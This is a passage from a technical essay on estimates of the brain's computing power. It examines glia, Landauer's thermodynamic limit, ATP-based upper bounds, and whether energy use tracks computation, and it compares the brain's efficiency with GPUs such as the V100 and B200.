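For any plausible number of glia, the estimated rate is between about 0.1 and 0.25 Hz. It could not exceed 0.29 Hz even if glia used no energy. The pump's share of the cortex's energy affects the estimate more than the number of glia does. If that share were 75 per cent instead of 50, there would be enough energy for a rate of 0.21 Hz even with three glia per neuron using 310 million ATP each.

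The old ratio of ten glial cells to one neuron is too high under all three assumptions in the table. With Lennie's figure for each glial cell, resting potentials would need about 4 billion ATP per neuron per second, but the cortex's total budget is only 3 billion.

### Do glia compute?

Carlsmith thinks the evidence that glia play some role in processing information is fairly strong. It is strongest for astrocytes, whose thin arms wrap around synapses and blood vessels. They have receptors for many of the chemicals that neurons release. When these receptors are active, calcium rises inside the astrocyte, which can then release its own transmitters. Astrocytes can also influence neurons by changing the concentration of ions around them, and they help form new synapses.

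The most direct evidence Carlsmith cites that glial activity matters for behaviour comes from zebrafish. Mu and colleagues (2019) found that astrocytes in these fish "accumulate evidence that current actions are ineffective" and then bring about a change in behaviour. Keeping a running total and comparing it with a threshold is a computation by any ordinary definition, but imitating it takes very little arithmetic. If every non-neuronal cell in the human brain kept such a total and updated it ten times a second, at 10 FLOP per update, the cells would together need about 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is 1 per cent of Carlsmith's central estimate.

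Carlsmith expects that including glia would less than double his estimate. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so if an average glial cell required as many FLOP as an average neuron, the total would roughly double. He thinks glia probably require fewer, because their signals are slower and they use much less energy. Kording also suggested a factor of two, but thought it hardly mattered because other errors in such estimates could be many orders of magnitude. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador doubted that glia are important to the brain's computing.

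#### Number of connections

The cell counts support a ratio of about one glial cell per neuron, and if only astrocytes compute, the relevant ratio is lower. But most of the FLOP in Carlsmith's formula for signalling come from synapses, so an astrocyte's connections may matter more than the number of astrocytes.

Carlsmith cites an estimate of about two million synapses per human astrocyte, but Lennie's densities suggest far fewer. A cubic millimetre of cortex has 700 million synapses and 38,000 glia, so if 20 to 40 per cent of the glia are astrocytes, there are 46,000 to 92,000 synapses per astrocyte. For the two million figure to be right, each synapse would have to belong to twenty or more astrocytes at once. Still, this lower range is about three to five times the 17,500 synapses of Lennie's average neuron, so an astrocyte that did something separate at each of its synapses could take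 more computation than a neuron.

The human cortex has more glia per neuron than the mouse cortex, and some popular accounts suggest that the extra glia help to explain human intelligence. *Conservation of glial density and cell type ratios within a brain region* reports that the ratio of glia to neurons in the neocortex rises with the fourth root of brain volume. But within a given region, the number of glia per unit of volume stays about the same across mammals, so the ratio rises because neurons are more spread out in larger brains.

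#### Speed

AI Impacts' *Glial Signaling* (2015) gives the clearest figures for how slow glia can be. When researchers touched glial cells in a rat's retina, waves of calcium spread outwards at about 14 micrometres per second. The largest waves were 400 micrometres across, so they would have taken around 14 seconds to reach that size. AI Impacts estimates that the waves travel about a million times slower than a spike, assuming a fast axon that conducts at around 14 metres per second. Spikes travel much more slowly in the cortex's thin axons, but still far faster than the waves.

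Other glial signals are faster and more local. In one study that Carlsmith cites, parts of astrocytes responded about 120 milliseconds after neurons became active. In another, stimulating a single synapse caused a calcium signal in a nearby astrocyte arm. Researchers had assumed that calcium signals could not be confined to one small part of an astrocyte.

The slowness of astrocyte signals also does not necessarily make their contribution to the estimate small. A spike lasts about a millisecond, but at Carlsmith's firing rates the average synapse receives only one every 1 to 10 seconds. An astrocyte signal that changes several times a second therefore changes more often than the average synapse receives a spike. If a computer had to track a separate calcium level at each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, ten times a second, with 10 FLOP per update, it would need 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This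 is 10 to 100 times Carlsmith's central estimate and reaches the top of his range.

Nobody has shown that the brain's tasks require this much detail. Most of the updates would be unnecessary if the calcium level simply decayed between spikes, because a computer could calculate the decay in one step when the next spike arrived. Glia would then add a few FLOP per synaptic event, which the upper part of Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100 FLOP easily covers. His conclusion that glia less than double the total is reasonable if astrocytes act as single units or respond only to incoming spikes, but it could be wrong by a large factor if each synapse has its own glial signal that keeps changing in complicated ways.

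A few glia signal quickly. Oligodendrocyte precursor cells receive synapses from neurons and can fire spikes. They make up only 2 to 3 per cent of the cells in grey matter and 8 to 9 per cent in white matter, so treating them as ordinary neurons would not change the total much.

#### Does low energy use mean little computation?

AI Impacts' review made the argument from energy before Carlsmith did. If glia did as much computing as neurons with far less energy, AI Impacts would expect them to fill most of the brain's volume. It would also be surprising if two kinds of cell in the same organ differed radically in efficiency. Carlsmith similarly argues that a brain with such efficient glia should have more glia than neurons. Energy is scarce, and he takes the neurons' much larger share of it as a sign that they do most of the signalling.

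A brain could not simply replace its neurons with glia. An animal dodging a predator needs signals that cross its brain in milliseconds, and calcium waves in glia are too slow for that. Even if glia could do slow, local work with much less energy than neurons, the brain would still need neurons for fast, long-distance work. The ratio of glia to neurons is therefore weak evidence of how much computing each cell type does.

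The energy also goes largely to processes that a FLOP count leaves out. In Lennie's budget, a third of the energy for a spike goes to carrying it along the axon. A longer axon needs more energy to deliver the same signal, but a computer needs no extra arithmetic to imitate it. Astrocytes signal mostly to their immediate surroundings and have no long axons to charge. An astrocyte could therefore use 3 per cent of a neuron's energy and still take much more than 3 per cent of the FLOP to imitate.

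AI Impacts calls the argument from energy only "mild evidence", which seems right. Low energy use makes it unlikely that glia send as many fast signals over long distances as neurons do. It is much weaker evidence of how many slowly changing chemical quantities a computer would have to track inside glia.

The estimate may already include much of what astrocytes do. Astrocytes affect how synapses strengthen and weaken, over seconds and over much longer periods, and Carlsmith separately allows up to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning. A forecaster who adds a further allowance for everything astrocytes do would count some of that activity twice.

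## Energy as an upper limit on the brain's computation

Estimates that count spikes and synapses could miss computation that nobody has recognised yet, in glia or elsewhere. An upper limit based on energy avoids this problem, because everything the brain computes has to run on its 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for one kind of computing step, erasing a bit. Dividing the 20 watts by this minimum gives an upper limit on how many bits the brain can erase per second, whichever cells do the computing.

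### Landauer's principle

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961. A one-bit memory can be in either of two states, 0 or 1. To erase it, a machine resets it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. But entropy, the logarithm of the number of states a system could be in, never falls for the memory and its surroundings taken together. If the memory's entropy falls, that of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, which happens when they absorb heat. For one bit, the minimum heat is

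E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings.

Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, argues in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020) that the principle follows almost trivially from basic thermodynamics. For the brain, the relevant temperature is that of the blood and skull, even on a cold day, because the brain has to get rid of its heat through them. At 310 K, or 37 °C, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can erase at most

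20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

The brain cannot use its whole 20 W for computation. Counting only the 8 W that goes into ATP lowers the limit to about 2.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second, and excluding the energy used for basic cell maintenance lowers it further. Carlsmith keeps the full 20 W because each of these corrections is smaller than a factor of ten.

The formula is also a simplification. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, points out that Landauer's version assumes two equally likely states and a single surrounding temperature. The brain constantly takes in new information and runs many computations at once, and its bits are not independent. Wolpert thinks a rigorous calculation would be a large research project, but he accepts the simple one as a rough first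 upper limit on erasures.

### From erased bits to FLOP

A FLOP turns two n-bit numbers into one, so a machine that does not keep the inputs erases at least n bits per FLOP. Under Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit, a 20 W computer at body temperature could therefore perform at most about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers.

Real circuits erase more than this because they also discard intermediate results. Carlsmith cites Hänninen and colleagues (2011), who estimated that the most efficient of the digital designs they compared erases 8n² bits when multiplying two n-bit numbers. For 8-bit numbers this is 512 bits, which lowers the limit to about 10¹⁹ multiplications per second. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a much smaller estimate of between n and n log n bits per operation. This is 8 to 24 bits for 8-bit numbers, so the limit would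 be 3 × 10²⁰ to 9 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

Carlsmith gives little weight to the limit of 10¹⁹ because analogue circuits may need far less energy than digital ones. An analogue circuit can multiply two 8-bit quantities with 4 to 8 transistors, compared with about 3,000 for a digital circuit. The brain's methods may not be as wasteful as a digital chip's.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, calculated a higher limit of 1.6 × 10²² irreversible operations per second by dividing 20 W by 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which he gave as the Landauer minimum at body temperature. The correct minimum is more than twice that, which accounts for the whole difference between his limit and 7 × 10²¹.

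Sandberg also compared the limit with a detailed simulation. He divided the operations among 100 billion neurons with 8,000 synapses each, which gave 20 million per synapse per second. With the correct minimum, the figure is about 8 million. Simulating every synapse with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations would take 1.2 million FLOP/s per synapse. The corrected figure allows about seven bit erasures per FLOP, but an ordinary 8-bit FLOP erases at least eight bits. A conventional computer at body temperature therefore could not quite run this simulation on 20 W, even with ideal hardware. Sandberg concluded that synapses are "fairly computationally efficient". Alternatively, most of the arithmetic in such a simulation may be irrelevant to what a synapse contributes to the brain's tasks.

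### Why the limit is not strict

Landauer's principle limits how many bits the brain can erase, but a computer might need more than one FLOP for every bit the brain erases. Some problems take a great deal of arithmetic without any loss of information. For example, a computer can need an enormous number of steps to find the two primes whose product is some large number. Multiplying the primes gives the large number back, so the answer contains all the information that was in the question. In principle, a physical process could get from the large number to its primes without erasing anything.

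Any computation can in principle avoid almost all erasure. An operation is logically reversible if its inputs can be worked out from its outputs. Addition becomes reversible if the machine keeps one of the two numbers along with the sum. A reversible computer stores its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards to undo the intermediate results instead of erasing them. According to Riedel, a method Charles Bennett published in 1989 slows large computations by a factor of two to three at worst. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020), Christiano therefore argues that the energy needed to erase bits cannot, on its own, set an upper limit on the FLOP/s required to match the brain.

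Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that reversible computing is still subject to Landauer's limit, because reusing the machine requires erasing the old input and everything it stored along the way, which cancels the energy savings. Riedel is sceptical of objections like this, because in most interesting computations the intermediate results take up far more memory than the inputs and outputs. Running the machine backwards clears the intermediate results, so only the inputs and outputs remain to be erased. Riedel's answer seems convincing for long computations but is weaker for short ones that start from a lot of data, such as recognising an object at a glance.

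A reversible computer also needs hardware that wastes almost no energy in other ways, and nobody has built a useful one. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020) that the closest examples are rudimentary systems such as simple oscillators. The main difficulty is making such systems fast without wasting energy.

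### Two assumptions about the brain

To turn a limit on erased bits into a limit on FLOP/s, Carlsmith must also assume that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that a single FLOP can replace such an operation.

#### Does a useful operation erase a bit?

Riedel gave Open Philanthropy the example of a rock flying at someone's head. Trillions of photons bounce off the rock towards the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to one decision, whether to dodge left or right, which means discarding nearly all of the incoming information. Human-written software also erases bits constantly. Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020) that computing systems in general usually erase about one bit per operation, because they rarely do many complicated things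 with a bit before discarding it.

Christiano is less sure that erasure is the natural default. He told Open Philanthropy that if proteins could multiply large matrices reversibly, the results would be as useful for deep learning as those of ordinary matrix multiplication, and brains might have relied on such a mechanism from the start. Kaplan did not find this example helpful. Christiano thinks the brain is extremely unlikely to work this way, but he bases this on the difficulty of building such machinery rather than on Landauer's principle.

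Carlsmith also finds the argument from machinery stronger. That argument replaces the first assumption with a similar one, that a useful operation uses at least kT ln 2 of energy whether or not it erases anything. The brain's known signals use far more. Lennie estimates that a cortical spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, and each releases about 25 kT, so a spike uses around 6 × 10¹⁰ kT. Wolpert describes a spike as carrying a single bit. Christiano allows about 10 bits, reasoning that a neuron firing once a second can time its spike to the nearest millisecond. Even at 10 bits per spike, each bit uses billions of times the minimum energy.

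Kaplan doubts that anything large and warm computes reversibly. Neurons have to make their signals strong enough to stand out from noise, and they depend on the diffusion of chemicals, which always increases entropy. But a study Wolpert co-wrote found that the computation done by ribosomes, which assemble proteins, uses only about a hundred times the Landauer minimum. He expects neurons to be much less efficient, but told Open Philanthropy that he does not know.

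Frank would not rule out nearly reversible processes in the brain, such as chemical reactions close to equilibrium and the slow changes involved in learning. As a first approximation, he would assume that these add only a little to the work of simulating the brain. This seems reasonable, since slow processes are unlikely to supply more operations than all the brain's other activity combined.

#### Can one FLOP replace it?

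Riedel told Open Philanthropy that he thinks it very unlikely that a computer needs more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. This assumes that an ordinary digital computer can simulate the brain's computation without much overhead, and he would be fairly shocked if that were false. Kaplan connects this assumption to the previous one by arguing that a brain that performed many complicated operations per erased bit would be close to thermodynamically reversible, and he thinks the brain is nowhere near that.

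A FLOP also involves much more computation than a one-bit operation. Riedel and Frank both suggest that simple logic operations would be a more natural unit for this comparison, and an 8-bit multiplication takes hundreds of them in ordinary circuits. Counting each one-bit operation as a FLOP therefore leaves a wide margin for error.

Wolpert warns that copying the brain in detail could take much more computation, because its biochemistry may directly carry out steps that are hard to simulate in silicon. This is a good objection to using the limit for brain emulation, but it applies less to Carlsmith's question, which is only about performing the brain's tasks.

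### Limits from ATP

Once the argument depends on the brain's machinery, kT ln 2 has no special importance. Any amount of energy that each useful operation is sure to use sets an upper limit on the brain's computation, and a larger amount sets a lower limit.

One molecule of ATP provides 25 kT, enough to erase about 36 bits, so if every operation takes at least one ATP, the limit is 36 times lower, at 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. The brain makes somewhat less ATP than this. Lennie estimates that the cortex uses 44 per cent of the brain's energy, and scaling up his ATP figure for the cortex gives 1.3 × 10²⁰ molecules per second for the whole brain. Zhu and Chen's spectroscopy figures give 1.1 to 1.3 × 10²⁰.

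Assuming one ATP per FLOP, Carlsmith rounds the limit to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Christiano would bet that the brain needs at least ten ATP to do as much useful computing as a FLOP. At ten ATP per FLOP, Carlsmith gets a limit of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s from the maximum of 2 × 10²⁰ ATP per second. The measured production of ATP would give a limit of about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

A synaptic event uses far more than ten ATP. A spike uses 2.4 billion ATP and reaches 17,500 synapses, which averages about 140,000 ATP per synaptic event. That includes the 84,000 that the synapse itself uses and a share of the energy for carrying the spike there. At 140,000 ATP each, even 2 × 10²⁰ ATP per second could power only 1.4 × 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. The lower sodium entry that Carter and Bean measured would reduce the energy per event to about 100,000 ATP and raise the limit to 2 × 10¹⁵ events per second.

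A calculation that Sandberg attributes to Karlheinz Meier uses rounder numbers than Lennie's. In it, 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second use 10 W and 10¹¹ spikes per second use another 10 W, which leaves no energy for resting potentials or housekeeping.

Boahen's estimate of 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second is about seven times the maximum implied by Lennie's figures, so it can be right only if human synapses use much less energy than Lennie assumed.

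The limit on synaptic events is far below the others, but it covers less, leaving out anything that happens between spikes, inside dendrites or in glia. It therefore limits the brain's computation only if most of that computation shows up at synapses, which Kaplan thinks is the most likely case. At Carlsmith's 1 to 100 FLOP per event, the limit corresponds to 1.4 × 10¹⁵ to 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and the upper end is close to the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain.

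### Merkle's estimate from moving an impulse

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, made an early estimate of this kind. He calculated the energy it takes to move a nerve impulse one millimetre. In an axon insulated with myelin, the impulse jumps between gaps in the insulation that are about a millimetre apart. Merkle treated one gap and one insulated stretch as a capacitor, which the impulse discharges and the cell then recharges. With a capacitance C of 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and a voltage V of 0.11 volts, the energy is

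½CV² = ½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

He put the brain's power use at 25 W and assumed that about 10 W of that goes to useful computing. Ten watts can power at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second.

To convert jumps into synaptic operations, Merkle needed to know the distance between synapses. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. Each synapse delays the signal by about a millisecond, so in that time the signal can pass through at most 100 synapses in a row, and it probably travels about 100 millimetres. He concluded that there is one synapse per millimetre and that the brain can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second.

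This is close to the 1.4 × 10¹⁵ from Lennie's figures, but only because two errors nearly cancel. A signal that follows a single path may pass one synapse per millimetre, but a spike travels down every branch of the axon at once, and Lennie's average neuron has 175 synapses per millimetre of axon within the cortex. Those branches have no myelin, and carrying a spike along one millimetre of them takes about 8 million ATP molecules, or 8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, which is about 160 times Merkle's figure. Merkle noted that axons without myelin use more energy, and saw this as a reason to treat his result as an upper limit.

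Merkle's final range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. The upper end is five times his energy limit because it comes from his separate count of synapses and impulses.

The table lists the limits in descending order. All of them assume 20 W except Merkle's, which assumes 10 W.

| What one operation uses | Maximum operations per second |
|---|---|
| One erased bit | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Eight erased bits, the least for an ordinary 8-bit FLOP | 9 × 10²⁰ |
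| One ATP | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Ten ATP | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 512 erased bits, for an 8-bit multiplication in digital circuits | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Moving an impulse one millimetre (Merkle) | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| One synaptic event (from Lennie's figures) | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |

### What a forecaster can rule out

Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that the brain's actual computation is almost certainly many orders of magnitude below the Landauer limit. He compared using the limit to estimating the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election from the population of the world. He still thinks the limit is a useful answer to people who say we have no idea how much the brain computes, or that matching the brain would take a detailed biophysical simulation.

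For example, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10⁴³ FLOP/s for a molecule-by-molecule emulation is more than 10²¹ times the Landauer limit, so a forecaster can ignore it as an estimate of what the brain's tasks require. In an earlier post, Sandberg used 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP/s "just to be on the safe side". This range is also too high if Carlsmith's two assumptions hold.

The limit is less decisive for the estimate of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s that comes from applying Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer network to every neuron. That estimate is below the limit of one FLOP per erased bit but ten times the limit of one FLOP per ATP, so the case against it depends on whether one molecule of ATP can power about ten FLOPs.

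These limits apply to what the brain can do on 20 W, but a computer that matches it may use much more power. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on the scale of Landauer's as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". A V100 chip, for instance, uses about a billion times kT ln 2 per FLOP.

An upper limit also doesn't establish the minimum, which could be far lower. Monteforte and Wolf (2010) found that a simple model of spiking neurons loses about one bit of information per neuron per spike. Sandberg applied this figure to 100 billion neurons firing once a second and got 10¹¹ bits per second, less than a ten-billionth of what the Landauer limit allows.

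The gap is even wider for some tasks. Sandberg points out that a person needs about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer does it in microseconds. Landauer's principle limits the brain to erasing at most 2.4 × 10²⁵ bits in that hour, but an efficient sorting program needs only about ten thousand comparisons.

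## Whether energy spent measures computation done

The brain's energy supply limits how often its neurons can fire, whatever the spikes are for. Some estimates make the stronger assumption that the processes that use the most energy do the most computing. Carlsmith's case for giving glia little weight relies partly on this assumption, and so do arguments about learning and the retina. It would be safe if every computing step used about the same amount of energy and nothing else used much. But in both brains and chips, moving information can take far more energy than computing with it.

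### Computation and communication in the cortex

Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, separated the energy the cortex uses for computation from the energy it uses for communication. They defined computation as a neuron combining incoming signals until it fires, and communication as sending the spike along the axon and releasing transmitter at the far end. They estimated that computation uses 0.2 W of ATP and that long-distance communication uses more than 20 times as much. A later version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, lowers computation to 0.1 W, or half a per cent of the brain's 20 W, and puts communication at 3.5 W, 35 times as much as computation.

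Even 0.1 W is far above the physical minimum. Levy and Calvert calculate that a neuron uses about 10⁸ times the lowest possible energy for each bit it computes. Their rate of 7 bits per second per neuron allows a rough check. If 16 billion cortical neurons use 0.2 W in total, each bit takes about 2 × 10⁻¹² joules, or 6 × 10⁸ times kT ln 2.

These results depend heavily on what counts as computation. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998 per cent of the energy to communication, 50,000 times as much as to computation, and predicted that one aspect of computation takes place close to the physical limit. By contrast, in Howarth and colleagues' older rat budget, receptors use more than twice as much energy as spikes, so if all receptor currents count as computation, computing takes more energy than sending spikes.

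*Brain power*, a commentary on the published version of the audit, contrasts the audit's division of energy by function with earlier work that divided it among different aspects of the cell. Dividing energy by function suits the question of computing power better, but researchers must decide what a neuron computes before they can measure the energy that computation uses.

### Moving data on a chip

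Engineers know what their chips compute, so they can measure the energy spent on computing separately from the energy spent on moving data. According to figures cited in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. A program that fetches new numbers for every addition therefore uses nearly a thousand times as much energy as one that does the same number of additions but keeps its numbers close by and uses each of them a thousand times.

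*Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* also puts branched neurons into ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, while keeping the total arithmetic the same. Networks with a quarter as many neurons, sending a quarter as many signals, recognised images about as well as the original. On hardware where communication uses most of the energy, the two designs could differ greatly in energy use despite doing the same amount of arithmetic, which would make energy use a poor measure of their computation.

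### Energy and mental effort

Effortful tasks raise the brain's energy use by only about 5 per cent, or about 1 W. If energy use followed computing closely, hard thinking should add much more. Jamadar and colleagues report that the regions involved in a task use more glucose, while the default mode regions, which are more active at rest, use relatively less until the task ends. Most of the change comes when a person begins a task, and making the task harder adds little.

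*The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* (Schölvinck, Howarth and Attwell, 2008) shows how a brain can perceive something new with almost no extra energy. It uses recordings from monkeys watching moving dots. When the dots moved at random, neurons in a motion-sensitive part of the visual cortex fired at about 20 Hz. When 14 per cent of the dots moved together, the neurons' responses carried enough information to identify the direction 82 per cent of the time. Neurons tuned to that direction fired 5.5 Hz faster, and those tuned to the opposite direction fired 1.6 Hz slower. Averaged over neurons tuned to all directions, the firing rate rose only to 21.4 Hz, an increase of 7 per cent.

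They made similar calculations for touch and hearing. Distinguishing two vibrations on the skin raised average firing by 0.6 per cent. Hearing a sequence of tones as two streams instead of one lowered it by 8 per cent. Since some of the cortex's energy use does not depend on firing, they estimated that local energy use changed by less than 6 per cent in each case. The information was mostly in which neurons fired, and the total number of spikes hardly changed. If the increases and decreases had balanced exactly, the animal could have perceived the motion with no extra energy.

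*An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* disputes the stronger claim that mental work leaves the brain's energy use unchanged. It cites animal experiments in which cognitive tasks depleted glucose in specific brain regions, and human scans that consistently show local increases in activity. These findings are compatible with a 5 per cent rise in the whole brain's energy use, because the active regions are only part of the brain.

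Solving a hard problem may take more than a twentieth of the brain's computing power despite the small increase in energy use, because the task relies on activity that was already under way. Jamadar and colleagues describe analyses suggesting that a much quieter brain would be slow to start on a new task. The resting brain also does other work, such as consolidating memories. A person staring at a wall may therefore be computing nearly as much as a person doing algebra. Alternatively, most of the energy may go to something other than computing. These explanations imply very different numbers of FLOP/s for the algebra, but whole-brain energy measurements cannot distinguish between them.

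### What underfed mice gave up

An experiment on mice shows more directly what some of the energy is for. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) restricted male mice's food for two to three weeks, until they fell to 85 per cent of their normal weight. They then recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while the mice watched films of natural scenes, letting them eat their fill before each recording so that hunger itself would not affect the results.

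Excitatory currents were 29 per cent smaller in underfed mice than in well-fed mice, so the neurons needed 29 per cent less ATP to reverse them. A fluorescent ATP sensor confirmed that the visual cortex was using less energy. Yet the neurons still fired as often. Their membranes had 22 per cent more electrical resistance, so a given current changed the voltage more, and their resting potential was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the firing threshold.

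These changes saved energy but made the neurons less precise, because random fluctuations in voltage were more likely to set off a spike. Neurons in this part of the cortex respond best to lines and edges at a particular angle. In the underfed mice, that tuning was 32 per cent broader, and the animals were worse at telling similar patterns apart. Giving them leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, restored the precision.

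Carlsmith's formula gives about the same FLOP/s requirement for the brains of both groups, assuming that they have the same number of synapses and that spikes arrive at the same rate. But the energy these synapses use differs by 29 per cent, and the quality of the result differs too. Here, energy corresponds to precision, which a FLOP count doesn't account for unless someone specifies how many bits each number has.

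It is unclear how widely this applies. The recordings came from one layer of one cortical area, and the follow-up study *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* found that male and female mice respond differently.

### Scaling up from the retina

The retina is one of the few neural circuits whose task is roughly known. It receives light through about 100 million photoreceptors and sends spikes to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. If a computer can do the same job, a forecaster can multiply the FLOP/s the computer needs by the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's to estimate what the brain would need. If size is measured by energy use, the ratio is about 4,000.

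The result depends first on how much computing the retina needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec put this at about 10⁹ operations per second, which gives 4 × 10¹² for the brain. Carlsmith estimates that several deep neural networks that predict the responses of individual neurons use 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell. Even at the low end, the retina's million output cells would need 10¹³ FLOP/s and the brain 4 × 10¹⁶, ten thousand times the estimate based on Moravec's figure.

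However, simple models may be good enough. Carlsmith lists one that applies a single nonlinear step to a weighted sum of its inputs. Its predictions had an 80 per cent correlation with the responses of retinal cells to a natural film. The cells' responses to repeated showings of the film had a correlation of 85 to 90 per cent with each other, so a more complicated model could predict them only slightly better.

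The ratio of 4,000 is also doubtful as a measure of computing. Photoreceptors use the most energy in the dark, because instead of firing spikes they maintain a current of ions that light reduces. Much of the retina's energy therefore goes to detecting light, and the energy ratio may understate how much more computing the brain does. But the brain also uses a lot of energy for long-distance communication, which pushes the ratio toward overstating it. Counting cells instead gives a ratio of less than 900, since the brain has 86 billion neurons and the retina has more than 100 million cells. Energy is not obviously a better measure than cell count, and Carlsmith gives retina-based estimates less weight than those based on spikes and synapses.

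### The energy left for learning

Carlsmith assumes that computing is proportional to energy use when he argues that learning would less than double the FLOP/s needed. He relies on Lennie's figures for three processes that together use 54 per cent of the cortex's energy: 28 per cent for the resting potentials of neurons, 13 per cent for reversing the ion flows that spikes cause, and 13 per cent for spiking itself.

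This counts the spikes twice. In Lennie's budget, everything associated with spikes takes 13 per cent of the energy, and most of that goes to reversing the ion flows. The correct total is 41 per cent, leaving 59 per cent. Even if all of the remainder went to learning, total FLOP/s would be 2.4 times the figure for ordinary signalling, compared with 1.9 times by Carlsmith's figures. The correction hardly affects an overall estimate that spans four orders of magnitude.

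The choice of energy budget matters more. In Yu and colleagues' budget for human grey matter, resting potentials and signalling leave only about 11 per cent for housekeeping, so including learning could raise the energy counted as computing by only about an eighth. A forecaster could also argue that resting potentials should not count as computing. If only the 13 per cent for spikes counts in Lennie's budget, the 59 per cent left after spikes and resting potentials is 4.5 times the energy counted. Neither budget measures learning, and the remainder in each includes all the routine maintenance of the cells.

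The adult brain's energy use may also be a poor guide to the years when people learn most. Jamadar and colleagues report that at the peak of early childhood development, the brain uses up to half of the body's basal energy, which supports the remodelling of synapses and glia. This share is high partly because a child's body is small, but growth and learning may well take a larger part of the brain's energy than they do in adults.

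Carlsmith supports the link between energy and computing by arguing that it would be somewhat surprising if the part of a computer that did 99 per cent of the information processing used less than half the energy. But when a chip fetches two numbers from memory and adds them, the adder does all the arithmetic and uses less than 0.002 per cent of the energy.

### Joules per FLOP

Accounts of the brain's efficiency often compare its power use with a computer's. Jamadar and colleagues call the brain remarkably energy-efficient because it runs on about 17 W, while a large computing cluster uses about 2 MW. They describe the gap as up to six orders of magnitude, but 2 MW is about 120,000 times 17 W, which is closer to five. Efficiency is work done per unit of energy, so the comparison would also need to include how much work the brain and the cluster each do.

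Dividing power by FLOP/s gives the energy used per FLOP. An Nvidia V100 uses about 300 W to perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 3 × 10⁻¹² joules per FLOP. The newer B200, in wide use by 2025, uses roughly 1,000 W to perform about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP. The brain's energy per FLOP depends on which estimate of its compute one accepts.

| Assumed FLOP/s for the brain | Joules per FLOP at 20 W | Brain's efficiency relative to a V100 | Relative to a B200 |
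|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 times | 0.2 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 150 times | 20 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 15,000 times | 2,000 times |

At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the brain is barely more efficient than a V100 and less efficient than a B200, but at the top it is thousands of times more efficient than either. The brain and the B200 would be equally efficient if the brain's work took about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is well within the range. The table somewhat overstates the chips' efficiency, because it uses their peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach, and leaves out the power for cooling and the rest of the server.

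Someone who assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s will find it extraordinarily efficient only because of that assumption, so its efficiency cannot serve as evidence for a high compute estimate.

### Is the brain close to its physical limits?

In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Jake Cannell argues from physics that the brain uses at most about ten times the energy that any device of its size would need to do the same work. If he is right, conventional computers could not become much more efficient than the brain, and AI that matched people would have little room left for rapid hardware improvement.

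Cannell argues that reliable computing takes more energy than Landauer's minimum, because at that minimum a bit is as likely to be wrong as right. He assumes 0.1 to 1 electronvolt per bit, about 5 to 50 times kT ln 2 at body temperature, and that a signal in a wire or axon uses this much energy for every nanometre it travels. For all the brain's wiring, at an average of 10 bits per second, this gives 0.1 to 1 W.

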